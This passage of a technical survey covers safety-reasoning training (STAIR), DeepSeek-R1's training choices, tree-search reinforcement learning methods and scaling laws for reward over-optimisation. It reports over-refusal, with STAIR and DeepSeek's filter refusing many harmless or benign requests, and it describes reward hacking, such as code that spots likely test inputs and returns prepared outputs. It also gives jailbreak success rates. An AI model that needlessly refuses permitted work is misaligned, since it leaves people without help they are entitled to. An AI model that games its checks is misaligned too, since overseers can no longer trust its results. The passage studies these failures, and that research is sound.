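Xie and colleagues measured how well their model's self-ratings separated correct from incorrect reasoning. The model rated a correct solution above an incorrect one 62% of the time on GSM8K but only 48% on MATH, compared with 50% for guessing. Including a reference answer in the rating prompt raised these figures to 75% and 77%. STAIR has no reference answers, though harmful content is probably easier to recognise than an error in competition mathematics. The gains on StrongReject, which a different model judged, suggest that STAIR's self-ratings were informative.

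A bias towards caution would be harder to detect, because STAIR used only the harmful prompts from XSTest, which also contains harmless questions that sound dangerous. A model that refused everything would have scored perfectly on the harmful prompts.

Two other groups tested STAIR on the harmless questions and found that it refused many of them. Cao and colleagues report that STAIR's Llama model answered 64.0% of the questions, compared with 93.6% for the original model and 97.2% for their own SFT model.

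Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *ARMOR*, tested STAIR's SFT stage and final model separately, which shows the effect of the search rounds:

| Measure | SFT stage | Three search rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests answered, average of eight tests | 9.4% | 4.9% |
| Success rate of two adaptive jailbreak methods | 57% | 40% |
| Harmless XSTest questions answered | 86.0% | 71.6% |

The search rounds halved the rate of harmful answers but doubled the rate of needless refusals, from 14.0% to 28.4%. Some of STAIR's improvement on jailbreak tests may therefore come from refusing more readily rather than judging risk better. AlpacaEval would not reveal this if few of its instructions sound dangerous.

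The reward's heavy penalty for wrong safety labels may contribute to the problem, though neither group traced the refusals to such labels. In STAIR's own results for the last round on Qwen, refusals of toxic prompts rose from 68% to 81%, but the score for privacy judgement fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

### Later versions

Several later methods keep STAIR's step-level preferences but use a separate model as the judge. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o score each reasoning step against a known correct analysis of the request. *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combined MCTS with step-level DPO to make search agents safer, and used DeepSeek-V3.2 to score the branches.

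*PRISM* (2025), a related method for models that read images, also uses GPT-4o to score individual steps. It does not pass safety scores back up the tree, because a bad final answer can lower the value of an earlier step that analysed the risk correctly. Averaging over many completions reduces this problem in STAIR but doesn't remove it. When the PRISM team trained a reimplementation of STAIR on their own 1,000 examples, the resulting model was substantially less safe than PRISM. But STAIR was designed for text and normally trains on far more data, so this is a weak test of the original method.

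STAIR's training format can also cause problems in other settings. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests models as agents, STAIR's Llama model sometimes reverted to its trained format of reasoning followed by a final answer. It wrote a long analysis and a refusal but left out the action field that the test required.

STAIR's reward also depends only on the final answer, so the reasoning before a safe refusal could still contain harmful material. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the final answers of several other safety-trained models became safer while much of their reasoning remained unsafe.

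## Why DeepSeek-R1 dropped tree search, and where it returned

TS-LLM ran the loop of search and training once and STAIR ran it three times, both on models with at most 8 billion parameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried and abandoned the same loop while developing DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists tree search and process reward models (PRMs) among the unsuccessful attempts. The released model learned mainly from whole answers scored by simple rules. Many developers followed this approach, and Yang and colleagues find that methods without a value model now dominate reinforcement learning for language models.

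### The two abandoned methods

DeepSeek's tree search closely followed AlphaZero. The team prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, so that a program could treat each step as a branch. They then used MCTS, guided by a pre-trained value model, to search for answers to a set of training questions. They trained both the policy and the value model on the results and repeated the process.

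Guo and colleagues give two reasons why this did not scale. One is that text has far more possible continuations than chess. They limited how many branches each node could have, but the search could then settle on the best line of reasoning in its small tree and miss a much better one outside it. Feng and colleagues had found that a similar limit hurt one of their searches in the Game of 24.

The other reason is that the value model was hard to train. It guides every step of the search, so its errors affect all the text the policy later learns from. AlphaZero depends on a value network that improves from round to round, and DeepSeek's team could not reproduce that improvement. They point out that predicting the result from a partial answer is especially hard for models that reason at length. Such a model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so the opening of an answer is a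 poor guide to the result. This fits the measurements in *VinePPO*, where a value network picked the best next step only slightly more often than chance.

The DeepSeek-R1 team raises three objections to process reward models (PRMs). First, a step is hard to define outside tidy mathematical derivations. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive at scale. Third, the team argues that a policy trained against a learned PRM will inevitably exploit the PRM's errors, citing earlier work on over-optimisation. Retraining the PRM to keep up takes more computation and complicates the process.

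Guo and colleagues publish no scores for their attempts with MCTS or the PRM, so readers cannot tell how far the methods fell short or how much tuning they received. They also say that their failures don't prove the methods cannot work. MCTS could improve answers at inference with a pre-trained value model, and the PRM was good at ranking finished answers. The negative result applies to using the methods repeatedly in training.

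### Rule-based rewards and GRPO

DeepSeek rewarded answers using a verifier instead of a learned score, checking mathematics against an answer key and programs against test cases. It gave a second reward, with equal weight, when the model put its reasoning between the required tags. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

The training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which replaces PPO's value model with a comparison between answers to the same question:

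1. The model writes 16 answers to a question.
2. The checking program gives each answer a reward r.
3. Each answer gets the advantage A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).
4. PPO's clipped formula makes answers with a positive A more likely and the others less likely, with a small KL penalty.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets 3.87 and the others −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO therefore needs coverage, as best-of-n does. Its advantages are also coarse, since every step in a correct answer gets the same credit, including mistaken detours.

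GRPO saves the memory and computation of a second large network, but it doesn't clearly train models better than PPO. In a mathematics test with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO with a common default value of the setting λ did much worse than GRPO, but after tuning λ it did nearly as well. λ controls how much PPO relies on the value model's predictions at later points in the answer. At the best value, 1.0, PPO ignores those later predictions and compares the final reward with a single prediction.

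The KL penalty also constrains the model less than in ordinary RLHF, because the team replaced the reference policy with the current one every 400 steps. The penalty limits how far the model moves between replacements, but the total distance from the original model can keep growing. That is reasonable when the reward comes from checking answers against a key. With a learned reward, it would remove one of the usual protections against over-optimisation.

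The team first applied this method to a base model without supervised fine-tuning. They trained this model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "check" and "wrong" became five to seven times as frequent. The model had learned to try an approach, notice a problem and try another within a single answer, which partly replaces a separate tree search.

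This internal search also runs longer on harder questions. On competition problems from 2024, the finished DeepSeek-R1 wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens of reasoning for easy problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest. It still benefited from a search across multiple answers. On the AIME, a majority vote over 64 answers raised its accuracy from 79.8% to 86.7%, and at least one of the 64 was correct for 90% of the problems. The same method raised the accuracy of GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

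### Four hundred steps with a learned reward

R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but its output was hard to read and it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. To make a usable product, DeepSeek alternated supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The table shows the intermediate models. The AlpacaEval and ArenaHard scores are win rates on general instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

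| Model | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero: rule-based rewards only | 77.9% | 24.7% | 53.6% |
| Dev1: SFT on a few thousand examples | 59.0% | 50.1% | 77.0% |
| Dev2: Dev1 plus rule-based rewards | 74.0% | 55.8% | 73.2% |
| Dev3: SFT on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 62.1% | 75.6% |
| R1: Dev3 plus rule-based and learned rewards | 79.8% | 87.6% | 92.3% |

The team collected most of Dev3's training examples by rejection sampling, keeping correct answers written by Dev2. Dev3 scored higher than Dev2 on the AIME, so training on filtered answers preserved the gain from reinforcement learning. The same examples also worked for smaller models. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on them reached 72.6% on the AIME, while a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps reached 47.0%. Supervised fine-tuning was clearly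 the better method at that size, but it relied on a much stronger model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

Helpfulness and harmlessness have no answer key, so DeepSeek trained a reward model for each. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, compared each pair four times in randomised order, and the team kept only pairs with a clear winner. They also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones. The safety model learned to separate safe from unsafe answers from 106,000 labelled examples. It scores both the reasoning and the final reply, while the helpfulness model scores only the reply.

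Guo and colleagues used these learned rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in the final stage. They set this limit because, with more steps, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. This is over-optimisation in a large commercial model, although the measure that fell was programming skill, not helpfulness itself.

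Those 400 steps also introduced general instructions to the final stage, and together these changes probably explain most of the large rise in AlpacaEval and ArenaHard scores. But the scores may exaggerate the improvement. DeepSeek-V3 compared the training pairs using the prompt format that ArenaHard uses for its judge, so answers that suit this style of judging earned higher rewards. Human votes provide some independent support. A week after its release, R1 tied for first place on Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous models, in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting.

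### TreeRL: branching where the model is uncertain

Later researchers found ways to use trees in training without the components that had troubled DeepSeek. *TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the answer check but uses neither a value model nor a PRM. It starts a tree with several complete answers, finds the tokens that had the lowest probability when the model chose them, and generates new endings from those points. Common branching points include "Since", "But" and "wait", where the reasoning could plausibly change direction.

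In the training runs, the program generated six answers per question, chose two branching points in each, and generated two new endings from each point, for a total of 6 × (1 + 2 × 2) = 30 answers. Because many of them share an opening, they take about as many tokens as 16 separate answers. On 500 olympiad-level problems, this tree search produced at least one correct answer for 56.9%, compared with 52.4% for 16 separate answers and 54.8% for a tree that branched at random points. Ordinary MCTS produced fewer correct answers than separate sampling with the same token budget.

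The tree also shows which steps helped. The value V of a step is the share of correct answers among all those that pass through it, and its reward is

R = [(V − V of the whole tree) + (V − V of the preceding step)] / √n,

where n is the number of answers that pass through the step. Suppose three of five answers are correct. One step leads to four of the answers, two of them correct, so its V is 0.5 and its reward is (−0.1 − 0.1)/√4 = −0.1. A later step on that branch leads to two answers, both correct. Its V is 1 and its reward is (0.4 + 0.5)/√2 = 0.64. GRPO would give every step in those two answers the same credit, including the weak first one. The division by √n stops shared openings from dominating the training, because they appear in many answers.

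The team compared the method with ChainRL, their name for reinforcement learning on 16 separate answers per question. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests and one programming test.

| Starting model | After SFT | ChainRL | TreeRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM4-9B | 24.7% | 27.2% | 29.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 36.0% | 41.6% | 44.5% |

The comparison equalises the number of tokens generated, but the tree version trains on nearly twice as many answers. When Hou and colleagues trained on only 16 of the 30 answers from each tree, the larger model's average fell to 41.3%, slightly below ChainRL. The main benefit therefore seems to be more training answers for the same number of tokens. Step rewards may need the extra answers to be accurate, since a V based on two or three answers is very noisy. The method also takes more time, which token counts don't measure. Writing the branches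 requires at least one extra round, and sampling took about twice as long as it did for separate answers.

### DeepSearch: tree search on the hardest problems

In *DeepSearch*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) returned to a method closer to MCTS and used it where ordinary sampling fails. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that had almost stopped improving after 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and selected problems it solved in fewer than a quarter of its attempts. The model learns little from such problems under GRPO, because often every answer in the group is wrong.

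The search grows a tree of reasoning steps and scores each finished answer 1 if it is correct and −1 otherwise. Steps near the end of the answer receive more of this score than earlier ones. To choose which node to expand, the program compares all unexpanded nodes in the tree at once instead of walking down from the root each time. It chooses mainly by the value of the node's parent, with a small bonus for depth. Under the backup rule, once a step has led to a correct answer, a later failure does not reduce its score.

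If no answer is correct, the program selects the wrong answer the model was most confident in and trains the model away from it. The reasoning is that confident mistakes are more likely to be systematic. When the search finds a correct answer to a problem the model still usually fails, the program stores the answer and reuses it in later rounds.

Wu and colleagues compared the search with continuing the earlier training. The baseline algorithm was DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They averaged scores over six mathematics tests.

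| Additional training | Steps | GPU hours | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 61.70% |
| DAPO | 325 | 326 | 61.78% |
| DAPO with a KL penalty | 785 | 789 | 62.08% |
| DAPO with a KL penalty | 1,875 | 1,883 | 62.02% |
| DeepSearch | 50 | 330 | 62.95% |

With equal computation, search gained 1.17 points more than ordinary training, and ordinary training did not close the gap even with almost six times as much computation. But that difference is small, and the result depends heavily on the details of the method. A plain MCTS version scored 60.27%, below the model it started from. The team reached the final score by changing the backup rule, the calculation of advantages and the choice of nodes. They measured each change on the same six tests, so some of the gain may come from choosing changes that happened to work on those tests. Selecting a random wrong answer instead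 of the most confident one gave 62.09%, practically the same as the longer DAPO runs.

The plain version's failure matches DeepSeek's experience that AlphaZero's recipe does not transfer easily. It also shows that the value model was not the only obstacle, because this search did not use one. Time was also an obstacle, since building a single tree for a very hard problem took about 18 minutes, even with the improved node selection.

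### OPTS-TTPO: branches counted in proportion

If training counts every piece of text in a search tree equally, the parts that the search explored most dominate, even if the model rarely writes anything like them. Suppose three answers share an opening, which the tree stores once. Their endings then count three times as heavily, relative to the opening, as they would if the answers were stored separately.

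Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026) correct this in *OPTS-TTPO* by giving each of the three endings a weight of one third. If one of them splits again into two, each new ending gets a sixth. They prove that the weighted training signal equals, on average, the signal from separate answers. In a test on a small Qwen3 model, adding 15 endings per tree increased the relative error of the unweighted signal from 0.125 to 0.488, while the weighted signal's error stayed between 0.122 and 0.126.

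The proof holds only if the program chooses where to branch before seeing how the answers turn out, but a useful search chooses afterwards. The search by Lu and colleagues looks for points where the value model predicted a much higher score than the answer received. If the value model predicts 0.8 after the third step and the final answer is wrong, the reasoning probably went wrong later, and a new ending from the third step has a good chance of success. Choosing branch points this way reintroduces some bias, which Lu and colleagues bound mathematically but do not remove, but it covers more of the rare good answers than branching at a fixed position does.

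The experiments trained four Qwen3 models with each method for 400 steps, sampling 4,096 answers or endings per step. The scores are average accuracies over 902 mathematics problems.

| Model | PPO | DAPO | OPTS-TTPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 50.1% | 49.5% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.9% | 59.1% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 63.1% | 60.5% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.9% | 68.9% | 68.8% |

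The tree method beat PPO on all four models, by 0.7 to 2.3 points, and roughly tied with DAPO on the strongest. It also brought back the value model that GRPO had eliminated, but that model's errors matter less than they did in DeepSeek's search. A bad prediction may waste samples on an unhelpful branching point, but the policy still generates every ending and the answer check scores it.

A separate experiment, without further training, shows how much the quality of the guide matters. The program added up to 15 new endings to each tree, using either the answer check or the learned value model to choose where to branch and which branch to follow. The search raised the expected reward by 0.119 with the answer check and by 0.025 with the value model. The larger gain requires the answer key, which nobody has when a user asks a new question.

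### What an answer check can miss

Checkable rewards are harder to exploit than learned ones, but they are still proxies. DeepSeek's 22,000 science questions were multiple choice, with four to eight options, and the program rewarded the correct letter regardless of the reasoning. If a model guesses among four options, about 4 of its 16 answers will be correct, and each gets the advantage of 1.73 calculated above. The effect of random guessing averages out over many questions, but GRPO would reinforce a shortcut that works more often than chance, just as it reinforces real knowledge. For example, a model could learn to prefer the most detailed option if the test writers tended to make correct options more detailed.

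Test suites miss mistakes too, and DeepSeek worked hard to reduce this risk. Thousands of its programming problems came from contest sites that do not publish their tests, so an earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate test inputs. The team used known correct solutions to remove invalid tests, then kept tests that exposed known incorrect solutions. This strengthens the check only against the kinds of mistake that human contestants had made. A model under heavy optimisation may still pass with other kinds of incorrect code, such as code that recognises likely test inputs and returns prepared outputs.

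DeepSeek also left mathematical proofs out of the training data because their correctness was too hard to determine automatically. This avoided relying on a weak check, but the model got no direct training in proofs. Qualities that the reward does not measure can suffer, as when R1-Zero mixed languages without any penalty. For the finished R1, the team added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the intended language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this kept the language consistent but slightly lowered programming scores.

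### From mathematics to alignment

The language reward is a small example of alignment by rule, since people prefer readable reasoning and a program can compute the reward by counting words. Yang and colleagues note that researchers have also used rule-based rewards to encode desired behaviour in safety-critical settings. Another option is to have a language model compare an answer with a reference answer. Guo and colleagues found that this method resists reward hacking when the correct answer is a phrase or a sentence, but is of limited use for long or open-ended writing. Most questions about whether a reply is helpful, honest or harmful are open-ended.

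For those questions, the tree methods lose the answer check that made them work. The step values in *TreeRL* are averages of checked results, so Hou and colleagues describe them as inherently resistant to reward hacking. If a reward model replaced the answer check, the same calculation would credit any step that led to answers the model overrates, and better exploration would find more of those answers. None of the three tree methods was tested on helpfulness or safety with a learned reward, or on a language model larger than 14 billion parameters.

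Training a model on mathematics does not also give it good general behaviour. R1-Zero won only 24.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 70.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model but had ordinary chat training. Between Dev1 and Dev2, rule-based rewards raised AIME accuracy by 15 points, while the ArenaHard score fell by almost 4 points.

The gap is larger in safety. DeepSeek tested its models on harmful questions, first as written and then combined with jailbreak prompts. A language model judged the replies.

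| Model | Unsafe replies, plain questions | Unsafe replies, with jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% |

R1 resisted jailbreaks much less well than V3, even though its final training included a safety reward. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute this to any single training stage, and reasoning may not be the cause, since STAIR made a model safer by teaching it to reason about risks. R1's large improvement in mathematics did not carry over to resisting jailbreaks. DeepSeek's external filter reduced unsafe replies to jailbreaks to 4.3%, but the system rejected 87.3% of those requests.

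Guo and colleagues describe reinforcement learning without a reliable reward as an open problem. For tasks such as writing, they used human-annotated examples for supervised training and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

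## Measuring over-optimisation with a stand-in for human judgement

DeepSeek's team limited its use of learned rewards to 400 steps because programming scores fell when training ran longer. To know in advance where to stop, a developer needs the whole curve of true quality against optimisation. Measuring that curve with people is expensive because neighbouring points differ only slightly, so each one needs many human comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of people.

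### A large reward model as the judge

The judge was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, and its score was defined as the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers written by the policy, always marking the answer it scored higher as the preferred one. The team trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the answers with the gold model throughout. They set the starting policy's average score to 0 and the standard deviation of the gold scores to 1.

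One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 found an answer with a gold score of 0.55. Scores on a single prompt are erratic like this, but averages over many prompts form smooth curves.

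The design measures only the gap between a proxy and the model that labelled its training data. Real labellers add a second gap, because people sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball. The gold model and the proxies also had the same architecture, so they may share errors that do not show up in the gold scores. For both reasons, quality as people would judge it could start to fall before the gold score does.

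### How far best-of-n moves the policy

Gao and colleagues plot gold reward against the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n they calculate it with a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive the formula, we give each possible answer a rank u, the share of the reference policy's answers that score below it. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u has density n · u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 draws must all rank lower. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n · u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average log of that factor over best-of-n answers, which is log n + (n − 1) · (average of log u). The average of log u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

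OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a rougher explanation. Best-of-n is roughly like choosing from the top 1/n of answers, which would give a distance of log n nats. The exact distance is slightly lower. It is 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats at n = 60,000, so sixty times as many draws add only about 4 nats.

The derivation assumes that the policy almost never writes the same answer twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound. If a policy has just two possible answers, each with probability 0.5, the most best-of-n can do is always return the better one, which puts it log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original policy. The formula gives 1.40 nats at n = 10 and keeps growing with n. It is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is much less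 than 1. Long, open-ended answers usually meet this condition for moderate n, but at n = 60,000 the condition fails if any answer has a probability of even one in a billion. The formula may therefore overstate the largest distances for prompts with short, predictable answers.

### The two fitted laws

The laws use d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a policy, doubling the change roughly quadruples the KL divergence, so d behaves more like an ordinary distance. The gain in gold reward over the starting policy was close to

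d · (α − β · d) for best-of-n, and

d · (α − β · log d) for reinforcement learning.

In each law, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Both values depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods.

For best-of-n, the derivative of the gain is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It returns to zero at twice that distance, d = α/β. For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β · log d − β, so the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β · e^(α/β − 1). It returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times the peak distance.

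Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n:

| Draws (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.83 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0 |

With these values, 16 draws achieve almost 80% of the best possible gain, and going far past the peak reduces that gain only slightly. Nobody will draw 200 billion answers to one prompt, so in practice best-of-n with this proxy would waste computation before it did serious harm. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because a developer can always continue training.

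Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, before running the experiment with n = 60,000. The law predicted the result well, which is much stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data. The reinforcement learning law is less certain. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small distances, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

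They found no satisfactory law for the proxy scores, which rose roughly in proportion to d but too irregularly for a straight line to predict them.

### Proxy size, policy size and the KL penalty

Larger proxies gave higher peaks and less over-optimisation. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the team could use one α for all sizes, and only β fell as the proxy grew. A small fall in β moves the peak much further out, because the peak distance depends on β exponentially. With α = 1, for example, lowering β from 0.40 to 0.35 would move the peak from 20 nats to 41 and raise the gain from 1.79 to 2.24. More preference data also helped, though without a clean pattern. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since proposed a law for the effect of data in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

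Policy size mattered less than the team expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, even though one might expect a more capable policy to find the proxy's errors sooner. With only two policy sizes tested, this is weak evidence about today's far larger models.

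Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy score at any given distance, but not the gold score. The penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, as stopping the training early would have done. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods. PPO moved much further from the reference policy than best-of-n for the same gain, and much further before gold reward fell, so a safe KL limit found for best-of-n can't be carried over to PPO. Some of that movement can be irrelevant to quality. For example, a policy that always writes "but" where it used to write "however" has moved away from the reference policy without necessarily changing either reward. A well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal at a low KL divergence. The two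 methods looked much more alike when plotted against proxy score instead. PPO showed a larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first but eventually reached a higher gold peak.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The fitted laws describe the fall in quality but don't explain it. Researchers usually discuss the cause in terms of Goodhart's law, the principle, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

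- **Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing high proxy scores also chooses lucky noise.
- **Extremal.** The proxy tracks the goal over the range where somebody checked it but not at extreme values. A reward model may learn that longer answers are better because this was true of every length in its training data, and then give high scores to answers of absurd length.
- **Causal.** The proxy and the goal go together without one producing the other. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative.
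- **Adversarial.** Another agent with its own aims manipulates the measure. In a story about colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

The regressional effect has an exact formula. Let X be the gold reward, Z an independent error and X + Z the proxy reward. If X and Z both follow normal distributions, then among answers with proxy reward c, the average gold reward is

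mean of X + (c − mean of X − mean of Z) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts the gold reward X from the proxy score X + Z, where Z is the error. This slope is the covariance of X and X + Z divided by the variance of X + Z. Because the error is independent of the gold reward, the covariance is Var(X). If the error and the gold reward have equal variance, the fraction is one half. An answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 2 points above average on the gold reward, and the other 2 points are error.

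The fraction is always positive, so gold reward keeps rising with proxy reward, but more slowly. Gao and colleagues prove that nearly the same formula holds when the error has another distribution within narrow bounds. Noise of this kind cannot make the gold reward curve turn down, so they attribute the fall, and most of the β term, to the extremal effect: optimisation produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, where its scores are less reliable. They interpret the regressional effect as the gap between the slope of the proxy curve and α. They did not expect to see the adversarial effect, because their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warn that the laws may not hold for models that can.

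### Errors with heavy tails

The formula also fails if very large errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, as with the sizes of financial losses. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when the reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

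The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of answers scoring above it to c/t, leaving the rest almost unchanged. Those answers score more than t, so they add at least about c to the average. If their original probability was p, the cost is roughly

(c/t) · log(c/(t · p)) nats.

With c = 10 and a heavy tail p = 1/t³, the policy gives these answers 1% of its probability at t = 1,000, and the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, it gives them 0.001%, and the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. With the exponential tail p = e^(−t), the divergence stays near 10 nats at both thresholds because log(1/p) grows as fast as t.

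In the heavy-tailed case, nearly all the policy's answers still come from the reference distribution, so their average true quality barely changes, provided true quality has a light tail. The proxy reward is enormous even with a KL limit. Kwa and colleagues also show that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty eventually raises true quality without bound. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, a related measure that penalises such rare extremes more heavily. A fixed Rényi budget then keeps the average proxy reward bounded, provided the tail is not too heavy.

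El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study simple selection of the options that score highest on a proxy, and find that the outcome depends on the distributions of the goal and the proxy's error. With normally distributed error, the proxy stays informative until selection becomes extreme. With exponential error and a goal that has a maximum, the goal rises and then levels off. With a power-law error whose tail is heavier than the goal's, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers, so further selection does harm. Even a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 may then be unsafe for choosing fewer than about the top 14% of options. The harm can be unlimited if the error's tail is heaviest for the worst options.

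Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. The larger model's scores for ordinary model-written text looked approximately normal, and random strings of tokens gave no clear sign of a heavy tail in either model. They also ran an automatic search for token sequences that the larger model overrates. A policy that wrote the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the reference policy and gain less than 0.03 in reward, so a KL penalty would easily prevent it. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, but its results do not support heavy tails as the cause of ordinary over-optimisation.

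Their preferred explanation for the fall that Gao and colleagues measured is that the proxy's error depends on true quality. One of their examples shows that a slight dependence is enough. True quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one standard deviation of average quality, and it is exact for all others. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has no heavy tail. Yet if a developer keeps only answers with a proxy score above 1, their average true quality is 0.74, and raising the threshold to 3 lowers it to 0.34, because mediocre answers with large positive errors outnumber the few excellent ones.

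Theorists have not settled how general this explanation is. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses a different formal model and concludes that dependence between the goal and the error does not change the nature of the effect when both have light tails.

### Over-optimisation in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β, the weight on the KL penalty. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

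Win rates rose with KL divergence and then fell. With weak KL constraints, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often performed best after a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately. The largest did so less, and hardly at all with IPO. IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers, instead of falling further as the gap grows. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate over-optimisation.

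Gao's law for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-n law, did about equally well. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than they are for either formula.

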